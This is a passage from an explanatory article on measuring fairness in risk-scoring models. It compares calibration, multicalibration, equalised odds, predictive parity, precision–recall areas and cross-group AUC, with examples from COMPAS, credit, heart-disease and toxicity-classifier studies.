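and the same bound holds for the equivalent gap in sufficiency. An excess loss of 0.0001 limits the gap to 4 percentage points. For a single group that makes up a share *q* of the population, the limit is 2 × √(excess loss / *q*). With the same excess loss, a group that is 5% of the population could have a gap of up to 9 points, so the guarantee is weaker for minorities.

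The bound is hard to use in an audit because nobody knows the loss of the best possible score. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the idea on the Adult data set, training a logistic regression to predict which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. They split the scores into ten bands and compared the observed rates by sex and by race. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped in every band, even when the model had no access to the group variable. Overlap is a lenient test and does not prove that the rates are equal. In another experiment, adding training data shrank the sufficiency gap, as the theory predicts.

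Their result depends on a sufficiently flexible model, enough data, and inputs that roughly predict group membership. The last condition matters when the same inputs imply different risks in different groups. In many places, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a model without access to sex will tend to overstate women's risk. More generally, Pfohl and colleagues show that the best model that ignores group membership satisfies sufficiency if groups differ only in how common each set of inputs is. If the same inputs carry different risks, a model is guaranteed to satisfy sufficiency only if it uses group membership.

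The finding weakens calibration as evidence of fairness. If ordinary training already tends to produce calibration, a model that passes the test may have been developed without considering fairness. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration within groups is an appropriate standard only where one would expect ordinary machine learning to be fair, given enough data.

### Calibrated scores that rank nobody

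A model can also be perfectly calibrated and have no ability to rank people, like Dawid's forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day. If a model gives everyone in each group that group's base rate, 29.2% for group A and 20% for group B, both AUCs are 0.5. The model therefore passes the calibration test and has an AUC gap of zero. With a threshold of 25%, it flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

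Dimitriadis and colleagues separate the two properties numerically by splitting the average squared error, known as the Brier score, into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Lower Brier scores are better. Uncertainty is the error from giving everyone the base rate, and in group B it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The base-rate model has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its Brier score is also 0.16. The original model, with its scores converted to risks, has no miscalibration either, but its discrimination component of 0.025 lowers its Brier score to 0.135.

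Someone could use calibrated scores to exclude people deliberately. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants. Black and white applicants in the same postcode default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live in postcodes where defaults are more common. The bank estimates risk from postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated for both groups, and it can use them to justify rejecting nearly all Black applicants, including many who would repay. The scheme resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

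Suppose that one such postcode has 100 applicants, 50 with a default risk of 5% and 50 with a risk of 35%. The bank assigns all of them a risk of 20%, which is correct on average. Because it refuses anyone above 15%, it refuses all 100, including the 50 whose risk is only 5%. If the bank had used the information it ignored, the AUC within that postcode would have been 0.73 instead of 0.5.

An AUC gap would help expose a bank that used detailed information for white applicants and only postcodes for Black applicants. It might not expose a bank that used only postcodes for everyone, because the model would rank applicants poorly in both groups. In that case, an auditor would have to compare the bank's model with one that used all the available data.

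### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, responded to this weakness by requiring calibration in many overlapping subgroups at once. They call a model multicalibrated if its predictions are accurate, within a chosen tolerance, at every risk level in every subgroup on a list. The list can be very long and might include every sufficiently large subgroup defined by a combination of four recorded characteristics, whether or not any of them is a protected characteristic such as race.

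The bank's scores fail this test if the list includes applicants in the postcode with a steady income and a clean credit history, because their predicted risk is 20% and their true rate is 5%. An algorithm can fix this by repeatedly finding a subgroup and a risk level where the average prediction is wrong, then shifting those predictions by the average error. It would lower the safe applicants' predicted risk to 5% and raise the others' to 35%, and the safe applicants would get their loans. Each shift reduces the squared error against the true risks, so the process eventually stops. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that it need not make the original model less accurate.

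Multicalibration therefore protects qualified members of a disadvantaged group if the data identify them. It can't help if the bank never collected income or credit history, or if the subgroup is too small to give a reliable average. It doesn't correct biased labels or equalise error rates. AUCs can also still differ between groups, for example because one group's records contain more information than another's.

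Multicalibration also saw little industrial use at first. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, attribute this to the need to list subgroups by hand, the computation required and the risk of making predictions worse. Their version, developed at Meta, needs only a list of characteristics. It trains decision trees to correct the original predictions, using those predictions as an extra input, and stops when further rounds no longer help on held-out data. In live tests on 27 of Meta's models, it significantly outperformed a standard recalibration method on 24. On another internal platform, it improved ECE for 86% of more than 120 models. These results show that multicalibration is practical at large scale, but the reported gains are in overall performance and provide little evidence of how any demographic group fared.

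Auditors can also search for subgroups in which a model performs poorly without changing the model. Neher and Wolfson's algorithm repeatedly splits patients by whichever characteristic best separates those whose risk the model overstates from those whose risk it understates. They applied it to six models that predict death after a heart attack. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure were consistently associated with differences in performance, so a check by sex alone would have missed some of these differences.

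### Recalibration by group

When a model is miscalibrated for a known group, the direct remedy is to fit a separate conversion from score to risk for each group. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, and isotonic regression fits a more flexible curve that never decreases. In the example where both base rates are 20%, group B keeps its old curve and group A's becomes 1 / (1 + exp(1.886 − *s*)). A score of 1 then means a predicted risk of 29% in group A and 40% in group B, and a clinic can apply one risk threshold to everyone. Each group's AUC stays at 0.76.

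The main objection to fitting a separate calibration curve for each group is that it requires using group membership. Two patients with the same score get different predictions because they belong to different groups, which many people would regard as discrimination in itself. In the United States, courts closely scrutinise government decisions based explicitly on race or sex. Some institutions also don't record group membership, or have too few members of a group to fit a reliable curve.

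Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that ignoring group membership can be more harmful, because a sex-neutral score exposes women to harsher decisions than their risk warrants. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. The state's Supreme Court accepted this in 2016, reasoning that it made predictions more accurate, but did not rule on whether it violated equal protection. Using race is more contentious. In the 2023 rewrite of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues discuss diabetes screening, where other researchers have argued that including race gives more precise and equitable estimates of risk.

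The reply is strongest when people with the same recorded inputs have different risks depending on their group. The developer may then have to use group membership to produce a score that a doctor or judge can interpret without knowing the person's group. If risks don't differ in this way, group membership adds no information about risk and the developer can leave it out.

Better calibration does not reliably make error rates more equal between groups. *KAISEN* applied Platt scaling separately to each group in 48 test runs on synthetic patient data. Calibration improved, but the gap in error rates between groups shrank in only 19 of the runs, and the average change in that gap was indistinguishable from zero.

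## Precision, false negatives and false positives

Groups A and B have equal AUCs and calibrated scores, but a single threshold still produces different errors in each. The table shows what happens to 1,000 people from each group when the model's user flags everyone who scores 0.5 or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 202 | 100 |
| Positives missed | 90 | 100 |
| Negatives flagged | 218 | 127 |
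| Negatives not flagged | 490 | 673 |
| False-negative rate | 31% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 31% | 16% |
| Precision | 48% | 44% |

Positives in group A have an average score of 1, so 31% of them fall below the threshold. Positives in group B have an average score equal to the threshold, 0.5, so half of them fall below it. Negatives also score lower in group B, so fewer of them are false positives.

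### Whose complaint each measure answers

Suppose the score predicts a disease and a clinic treats everyone it flags. A sick person in group B can object that the clinic misses half of the sick people in their group but only 31% of those in group A. Equal opportunity, as defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), rules out this difference by requiring equal true-positive rates, and therefore equal false-negative rates.

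A healthy person in group A has a different complaint, because the clinic wrongly flags 31% of healthy people in A and only 16% in B. Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in the same paper, covers both complaints. In the notation used for calibration, it requires

P(flagged | *Y* = *y*, group A) = P(flagged | *Y* = *y*, group B), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

Someone who has just been flagged doesn't yet know whether they are a positive, so precision is the measure that concerns them. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls equal precision across groups "predictive parity".

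Which error is most serious depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Hardt and colleagues had in mind positives who deserve a good decision, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. If a court detains the people it flags, the people with the strongest claim to a good decision are the negatives, who would not have reoffended, so the same idea requires equal false-positive rates.

Groups A and B satisfy calibration but not predictive parity, because precision is the average risk of everyone above the threshold, and group A has more people far above it. Chouldechova notes that the two conditions are equivalent when a score has only two values.

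Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, connect these measures to people's welfare. They give conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, an economic concept meaning roughly that nobody would prefer another person's treatment. They also give conditions under which predictive parity is equivalent to what they call prejudice-freeness. Without such conditions, they find no theoretical connection between statistical and welfare-based definitions of fairness.

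### Changing the threshold for group B

The user could try to remove the differences by giving group B its own threshold. The table shows two attempts, with group A's threshold fixed at 0.5.

| | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Risk at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 48% | 29% |
| Group B, threshold 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 44% | 29% |
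| Group B, threshold 0 | 31% | 31% | 36% | 20% |
| Group B, threshold 0.71 | 58% | 11% | 48% | 34% |

A threshold of 0 achieves equalised odds but widens the precision gap from 4 to 12 percentage points. A threshold of 0.71 achieves predictive parity, but the score then misses 58% of the positives in group B. The two corrections move the threshold in opposite directions, so improving one measure worsens the other.

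Both corrections also apply a different risk cut-off to each group. With equalised odds, the clinic treats a person in group B with a 25% risk but not a person in group A with the same risk. With predictive parity, it treats a person with a 30% risk only if they belong to group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that tools with coarse categories can hide these differences. A tool that reports only "high risk" or "low risk" could have the same precision in both groups because its developer used a different cut-off for each.

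### Why precision and error rates conflict

Chouldechova explains the conflict with an identity that holds for any confusion table. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FNR and FPR its false negative and false positive rates, and PPV its precision (positive predictive value).

1. The share of the group who are flagged positives is *p*(1 − FNR).
2. The share who are flagged negatives is (1 − *p*)FPR.
3. Among flagged people, the ratio of negatives to positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so (1 − *p*)FPR divided by *p*(1 − FNR) must equal that ratio.

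Rearranging gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and false-negative rate, their false-positive rates must be proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of being a positive, which are 0.41 in group A and 0.25 in group B. Predictive parity and equalised odds are therefore incompatible when base rates differ, except in extreme cases such as a threshold so high that it flags no negatives. This conflict underlies the dispute over the COMPAS score, in which critics compared error rates and the developer compared precision.

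Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem that doesn't need a threshold. It concerns three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, as defined above.
- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average reported risk in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average reported risk in both groups.

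By the theorem, a score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. This applies to any method of producing scores, including human judgement.

A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average reported risk of negatives and *y* that of positives, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average equal to its base rate, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to

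*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

If the groups have different base rates, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy this equation for both groups only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. That requires perfect prediction, with a reported risk of 0% for every negative and 100% for every positive.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. When base rates are exactly equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three.

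Equal AUC is not one of the conditions in this theorem. Groups A and B have different base rates and imperfect predictions, yet their scores are calibrated and their AUCs are equal. The scores fail the balance conditions because the average reported risk for positives is 42% in group A and 32% in group B, and for negatives it is 24% in group A and 17% in group B.

An auditor can therefore require both equal AUC and calibration, as Matos and colleagues recommend. But the two are compatible partly because the AUC does not depend on how high or low a group's scores are overall, whereas the balance conditions do.

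Equal AUC can conflict with equal precision and equal false-negative rates. Suppose a court requires 48% precision and a 31% false-negative rate in both groups. By Chouldechova's identity, the false-positive rate must then be 31% in group A and 19% in group B. Group B's ROC curve doesn't reach that combination of error rates. If the scores follow bell curves of equal variance, group B's AUC would have to rise from 0.76 to about 0.84, so meeting both requirements would create an AUC gap of 0.08.

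### Precision–recall curves and the base rate

Precision depends on the base rate, so when both groups have error rates of 31%, precision is 48% in group A and 36% in group B. The area under the precision–recall curve also depends on the base rate (recall is another name for the true-positive rate), but many researchers prefer it to the AUC when positives are rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 424 papers that recommend it for this reason, 167 of them without citing a source.

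McDermott and colleagues wrote the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of [FPR(*t*) / flagged(*t*)].

Both averages use each positive's score in turn as the threshold *t*, and flagged(*t*) is the share of all people who score above *t*. The base rate *p* appears only in the formula for the precision–recall area, and it also affects flagged(*t*). Groups A and B have the same ROC curve, but their precision–recall areas are 0.57 and 0.46. That gap of 0.11 comes from the difference in base rates, and an auditor could mistake it for bias.

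The division by flagged(*t*) also gives more weight to mistakes among high scorers. If a negative ranks immediately above a positive, swapping them raises the AUC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but raises the precision–recall area more if the pair is near the top. High scorers tend to come from the group with the higher base rate, so a developer who selects models by precision–recall area will tend to improve the ranking in that group first. McDermott and colleagues prove an extreme case, in which the score is calibrated in the group with the lower base rate and that base rate approaches zero. The swap that most increases the precision–recall area is then almost certain to be between two members of the other group.

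They then simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. At each step they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways and kept the best result. Choosing the result with the highest overall AUC raised the AUC in both groups, but choosing the one with the largest area under the precision–recall curve raised the AUC in the group with more positives and lowered it in the other.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Across four standard data sets, each split by sex and by race, results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. But as base rates diverged, the area under the precision–recall curve increasingly favoured the group with more positives.

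McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC for comparing models before anyone has settled on a use, for screening in which missed cases do serious harm, and for sharing scarce resources fairly between groups. They prefer the area under the precision–recall curve when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. Their argument is about choosing a model, and low precision can still do harm. If a flag leads to surgery or arrest, a precision of 36% in group B means that 64% of the people who face it are false positives, even if the base rate fully explains the low precision.

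### The infra-marginality objection

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a difference in error rates is poor evidence of unfair treatment. In their view, the fairness of a decision rule depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 for groups A and B corresponds to a risk of 29% in both, so people with the same risk get the same decision regardless of group.

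Error rates and precision also depend on people whose risk is well above or below the threshold, whom economists call infra-marginal. Group A has more high-risk people, so it has more correct flags and more false alarms even though both groups face the same threshold. Economists had already encountered this problem in tests for discrimination by human decision-makers.

The objection has practical consequences because correcting the error rates means changing the standard. Moving group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0 flags another 158 people per 1,000, of whom 38 are positives and 120 are negatives. Whether this helps group B depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes. A risk threshold of 29% is right if a missed positive is about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Matos and colleagues give a formula for net benefit, which in the present terms is

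net benefit = *p*(1 − FNR) − *w*(1 − *p*)FPR,

where *w* is the odds at the risk threshold, here 0.41. The change lowers group B's net benefit from 0.048 to 0.037. That is equivalent to going from 48 correct flags per 1,000 people, with no false alarms, to 37. If a missed positive were really four times as bad, the best risk threshold would be 20%, but it would be 20% for group A as well.

Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated a similar effect for defendants in Broward County, Florida, using their own model of the risk of rearrest for violence. They assumed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25%. The best way to equalise false-positive rates was to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (They print these two figures the other way round, but then say that white defendants face the stricter standard.)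 This would jail some white defendants whose risk was below 25% and free some higher-risk Black defendants, whose release might harm mainly Black communities.

They also show that a lower false-positive rate is not always an improvement. When they made the model worse for Black defendants by averaging the risks of high-risk and low-risk people, the group's false-positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only once the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

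Changes in policing can have a similar effect. Suppose police arrest another 300 people from group A for minor offences, and that all of them score below the threshold and never reoffend. The false-positive rate in group A falls from 31% to 22%, although the court still wrongly flags the same 218 people.

The objection also applies to the AUC gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel group equal AUC with equal error rates because AUC also depends on how risk is distributed within each group. They criticize it less strongly, calling AUC a reasonable if imperfect summary of predictive performance because it adjusts for differences in base rates.

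### The case for comparing error rates

Error rates describe what happens to people, which is the strongest reason to look at them. Chouldechova considers a court that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. The difference between two groups' average penalties is then the difference between the longest and shortest penalties, multiplied by the difference in the groups' flagging rates. If the penalties are 12 months and 3 months, people in group A who would not reoffend serve an average of about 1.35 months more than their counterparts in group B.

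Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that precision is mainly relevant to what a decision-maker should believe, while fairness usually concerns what the decision-maker does. She gives the example of a doctor who recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat got into the house. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but the disease is fatal without prompt treatment. The right action depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be, as well as on how likely the baby is to have rabies.

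Two groups can have equal precision but very different error rates. In Hellman's invented example of a medical test, a positive result is right about 75% of the time for both Greens and Blues. But the test misses 9% of sick Greens and 58% of sick Blues, and it wrongly flags 59% of healthy Greens and 8% of healthy Blues.

She adds that unequal accuracy between groups is hard to judge without knowing its direction. An exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately could give men marks that are too high, too low or a mixture of both. Similarly, an AUC gap shows that a model ranks one group less well, but not whether that group's members gain or lose as a result.

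Hellman's own measure is the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate. She reasons that the errors a society tolerates show how it weighs the two mistakes, as in the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Applying different ratios to different races would then be like requiring less proof to convict Black defendants than white ones.

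With the shared threshold of 0.5, the ratio is 1 in group A and 0.32 in group B. This looks like a double standard, but both groups face the same 29% cut-off. Hellman accepts the point. She agrees that the ratio reflects the risks of everyone in the group and cannot by itself show that a decision-maker weighs mistakes differently. She treats unequal ratios as a reason for suspicion, on two grounds:

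- The base rates may be wrong, for example because they come from biased arrest records.
- The base rates may be right but the result of earlier injustice. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, a score that counts education against them makes them pay for that injustice again.

Hellman's reply is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a gap in error rates once the scores pass a calibration test. Applying a single threshold to scores from a model trained on biased records is fair only with respect to those records. But the reply is a stronger reason to investigate the gap than to close it, because equalising error rates measured with biased labels does not necessarily equalise the errors that people actually suffer.

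Her preferred remedy is a more accurate model, which would use race, if necessary, to decide which other inputs to rely on. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants. Defenders of a single threshold also have reason to support a more accurate model. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far decisions depart from a single threshold on true risk, and proves that, for well-behaved data, greater accuracy means smaller departures, within a margin, both overall and in each group.

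Another objection is to using a single threshold. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias build in the decision-maker's interests because they count departures from profit maximisation as bias. He would study how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare between and within groups. The best threshold for a lender, for instance, may not be the best for borrowers. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be justified if mistakes harm some people more than others or if decisions affect people outside the transaction. This weakens the case for one threshold everywhere, but it gives no reason to expect the right thresholds to equalise error rates.

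Hardt and colleagues show why statistics alone can't settle whether a model is fair. In their example, one model combines a person's driving record with something like their great-great-grandfather's profession, which matters only because it reveals their group. Another uses wealth, which directly affects whether people repay and also differs between groups. Many people would call the first model profiling but accept the second. Yet the two cases are constructed so that scores, outcomes and group membership have the same joint distribution. The AUC gap, calibration and error rates are therefore identical, and an auditor has to know what the inputs mean to tell the cases apart.

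### Equalised odds when the ROC curves differ

Groups A and B can reach equalised odds through a change of threshold because their ROC curves are the same. The opposite case is also possible, with equal error rates and unequal AUCs. Suppose that two other groups have ROC curves made of straight lines between these points:

| | False-positive rate, true-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Group C | (0, 0), (0.3, 0.7), (1, 1) | 0.70 |
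| Group D | (0, 0), (0.1, 0.5), (0.3, 0.7), (0.5, 0.9), (1, 1) | 0.78 |

This could happen if a clinic has only a yes-or-no test for group C but a more detailed scale for group D. At the threshold where both curves pass through (0.3, 0.7), the model wrongly flags 30% of negatives and misses 30% of positives in each group, so equalised odds holds exactly despite an AUC gap of 0.08. The gap would matter if the clinic wanted to find 90% of positives. It would then have to flag 50% of negatives in group D and 77% in group C, where it would flag everyone with a positive test and a random selection of the rest.

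Hardt and colleagues use this geometry to find which error rates a decision-maker can equalise. An ordinary threshold gives a point on a group's ROC curve. Choosing at random between two thresholds gives a point on the straight line between their points, so the decision-maker can also reach points below the curve. Equalised odds requires one point that is attainable in every group, and the best attainable points follow whichever curve is lowest at each false-positive rate.

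Equalised odds may therefore require worse decisions for the group with the better curve. Suppose the clinic can tolerate false alarms for only 10% of negatives. It could then find 50% of positives in group D, but at most 23% in group C, by flagging a random third of the people with a positive test. To satisfy equalised odds, it has to reduce the figure in group D to 23%, for example by choosing at random among people it could have ranked, even though this doesn't benefit group C.

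Equal opportunity is less restrictive because it requires only equal true-positive rates. The clinic can choose a point on each group's ROC curve that gives the same true-positive rate and let the false-positive rates differ, without making any decisions at random.

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each rule with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, divided into four racial groups. Positives were people who did not fall 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. The researchers imagined a lender that profits from a loan if the applicant has at least an 82% chance of being a positive.

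| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

The scores were most accurate for white applicants. Equalised odds prevented the lender from using that extra accuracy, so it cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity did. Hardt and colleagues regard this cost as an incentive, because the lender could recover some of it by collecting better information about the groups it predicts poorly. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that even with excellent information, false-positive rates would generally still differ as long as prediction is imperfect and base rates are unequal. Until the predictions improve, some borrowers also lose out. In this example, equalised odds made it slightly harder in every group for people who would have repaid to get a loan.

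## Comparing people from different groups

A within-group AUC measures how well a score ranks members of the same group, but many decisions rank people from different groups together. If a clinic keeps one waiting list, a sick person in group B competes for a place with healthy people in group A. Students from every group likewise compete for help from a college's single tutoring budget. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns that comparing AUCs between groups can mislead because it ignores how one group's positives rank against another group's negatives.

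Suppose the clinic ranks 1,000 people from each group on one list and admits the 647 with the highest scores. The cut-off is then 0.5, the same as the earlier shared threshold, so the clinic turns away half of the sick people in group B while admitting 218 healthy people from group A. The within-group AUCs are both 0.76, which gives no reason to expect this result.

### Cross-group AUC

Kallus and Zhou proposed the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, to measure this kind of ranking. For two groups *g* and *h*,

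xAUC(*g*, *h*) = P(a random positive from *g* scores higher than a random negative from *h*).

The order of the groups matters, so each pair of groups has two xAUCs, and the xAUC gap is the difference between them. For normal scores, the earlier formula for the AUC still works, with the two means taken from different groups. Positives in group A score 1 on average and negatives in group B score −0.5, a distance of 1.5, so xAUC(A, B) is Φ(1.5 / √2), or 0.86. Positives in group B average 0.5 and negatives in group A average 0, so xAUC(B, A) is Φ(0.5 / √2), or 0.64. The xAUC gap is 0.22, although the AUC gap is zero.

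The gap disadvantages different people depending on what a high score leads to. If it leads to treatment, the gap disadvantages sick people in group B, who outrank healthy people in group A only 64% of the time. If it leads to detention, the gap disadvantages people in group A who would not reoffend. They score above group B's reoffenders 36% of the time, while non-reoffenders in group B score above group A's reoffenders only 14% of the time.

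The gap between A and B arises because everyone in group B scores half a point lower on average, but groups with the same average scores can also have a gap. Suppose negatives average 0 and positives average 1 in two other groups. In the first group, the variance is 0.5 for positives and 1.5 for negatives, and in the second these variances are swapped. Both within-group AUCs are still 0.76, but the xAUCs are 0.84 and 0.72.

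### How the overall AUC combines the groups

Kallus and Zhou also show that the overall AUC, computed on everyone together, is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group values:

AUC = Σ (share of positives who are in *g*) × (share of negatives who are in *h*) × xAUC(*g*, *h*),

summed over every combination of *g* and *h*. When *g* and *h* are the same group, the xAUC is simply that group's AUC. With 1,000 people in each group, 292 of the 492 positives and 708 of the 1,508 negatives are in group A, which gives these weights:

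| Positive from | Negative from | Share of all pairs | Probability that the positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 28% | 0.76 |
| A | B | 31% | 0.86 |
| B | A | 19% | 0.64 |
| B | B | 22% | 0.76 |

Half of all pairs contain one person from each group, and an AUC gap excludes them all. The overall AUC of 0.77 includes them, but the high and low values largely cancel out, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

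An auditor can also combine the rows by group. A random positive from group A outscores a random negative from the whole population 81% of the time, compared with 70% for one from group B. Kallus and Zhou call this rate a balanced xAUC, and other researchers use the term pairwise ranking fairness when it is equal across groups. This measure suits a single waiting list, because a sick person competes with all the healthy people on the list, whatever their group. An auditor can make the matching comparison for negatives by measuring how often a random positive outscores a negative from each group.

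The number of separate values grows quickly with the number of groups. Ten groups have ten within-group AUCs and 90 xAUCs. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* reduces the xAUCs to two per group by comparing each group's positives with the pooled negatives of all other groups, and its negatives with their pooled positives. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a single group-level AUC for each group, which covers every pair of a positive and a negative in which at least one person belongs to the group.

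They applied it to PREVENT, a set of equations that American doctors use to predict heart disease and stroke, with a test set of 166,088 patients. The within-group AUCs were almost equal for Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients, at 0.781 and 0.777, but the group-level AUC was 0.710 for Hispanic patients and 0.785 for non-Hispanic patients. Asian patients had a slightly higher within-group AUC than Black and white patients but a much lower group-level AUC.

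These differences are hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a related statistic that takes account of when each patient fell ill, the order of the groups reversed. Hispanic patients had the higher group-level value, 0.841 against 0.775, and Asian patients had the highest of the three racial groups. Group-level AUC can also miss the problem that motivated it. Groups A and B both have a group-level AUC of 0.77 because both values include the same cross-group pairs, some ranked well and others badly. With only two groups, reporting both xAUCs is simple enough and gives an auditor more information.

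### Reoffending, income and heart disease

Kallus and Zhou tested xAUC on the data behind the dispute over COMPAS, in which the developer had cited within-group AUCs to defend the score. They trained their own logistic regression instead of using the COMPAS scores. They fitted it to the records of 6,167 defendants, including age and prior arrests, and tested it on defendants the model had not seen. A higher score predicts that a person will *not* reoffend, so the positives are people who did not reoffend within two years. Each cell in the table gives the probability that a non-reoffender from the row's group scored higher than a reoffender from the column's group.

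| | Black reoffender | White reoffender |
|---|---|---|
| Black non-reoffender | 0.737 | 0.604 |
| White non-reoffender | 0.813 | 0.701 |

Within each group, the model ranked Black defendants slightly more accurately than white defendants, with AUCs of 0.737 and 0.701. Across groups, a Black defendant who did not reoffend scored higher than a white defendant who did in only 60.4% of pairs. With the groups reversed, the figure was 81.3%. The difference of 0.21 is far too large to be sampling error, since the standard errors are about 0.02. A second model, which Kallus and Zhou trained specifically to rank people well, had almost the same gap.

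Kallus and Zhou then asked which defendants account for the gap. A random non-reoffender of either race outscored a Black reoffender 76.6% of the time but a white reoffender only 64.1% of the time. The difference between non-reoffenders was smaller. Black non-reoffenders outscored a random reoffender of either race 69.8% of the time, and white non-reoffenders did so 78.1% of the time. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the model scored white reoffenders in particular too favorably. Fifteen white reoffenders scored higher than nearly every Black defendant who did not reoffend.

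The same pattern appears in the Adult data set, where positives are high earners. The within-group AUC was again higher for Black people (0.923) than for white people (0.898). But Black high earners outscored white low earners 86.5% of the time, while white high earners outscored Black low earners 94.4% of the time. A lender that used this score to choose customers would be more likely to pass over a well-paid Black applicant for a poorly paid white one than to pass over a well-paid white applicant for a poorly paid Black one.

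The Framingham study, a long-running study of heart disease in a Massachusetts town, provides the closest real counterpart to groups A and B. A model predicted which participants would develop coronary heart disease within ten years, and its within-group AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. A man who developed the disease scored higher than a woman who didn't in 79.5% of such pairs, but a woman who developed it scored higher than a man who didn't in only 73.7%. If doctors gave preventive care to the highest scorers, a woman who needed it would be more likely to lose her place to a man who didn't than the reverse.

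### Harmless comments that mention an identity

Researchers at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, arrived at nearly the same measures while studying software that scores online comments for toxicity. They define a toxic comment as one rude or disrespectful enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. Early models learned to associate words such as "gay" with toxicity, because people often use them in abuse. Each group consists of the comments that mention a particular identity, and the positives are the toxic comments.

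Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compare each group with the "background", meaning all the other comments. Consider a harmless comment such as "My brother is gay and lives in Leeds". Three measures test how the model treats comments of this kind:

- Subgroup AUC compares harmless comments that mention the identity with toxic comments that also mention it. A low value means that the model can't tell abuse of gay people from ordinary talk about them.
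- Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC compares harmless comments that mention the identity with toxic comments that don't. A low value means that the comment about the brother often scores higher than real abuse, so a moderator who removes high-scoring comments will tend to remove it too. These are false positives.
- Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC compares toxic comments that mention the identity with harmless comments that don't. A low value means that abuse of gay people often scores lower than harmless talk about other subjects, so a moderator will tend to miss it. These are false negatives.

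Subgroup AUC is a within-group AUC, and the other two are the xAUCs between the group and the background.

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of the toxicity model in Perspective, Jigsaw's public scoring service, on 77,000 artificial sentences that were plainly toxic or plainly harmless. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly when both contained the word, but more often than not it scored harmless sentences with the word higher than toxic sentences without it. Jigsaw trained the later version on additional harmless comments mentioning such identities, and its BPSN AUC was 0.91. An AUC gap would have shown almost none of this improvement, because the subgroup AUC only rose from 0.98 to 1.0.

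On real comments, the later version improved mainly on short ones, where the training data had been most unbalanced and Jigsaw had added the most examples. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less.

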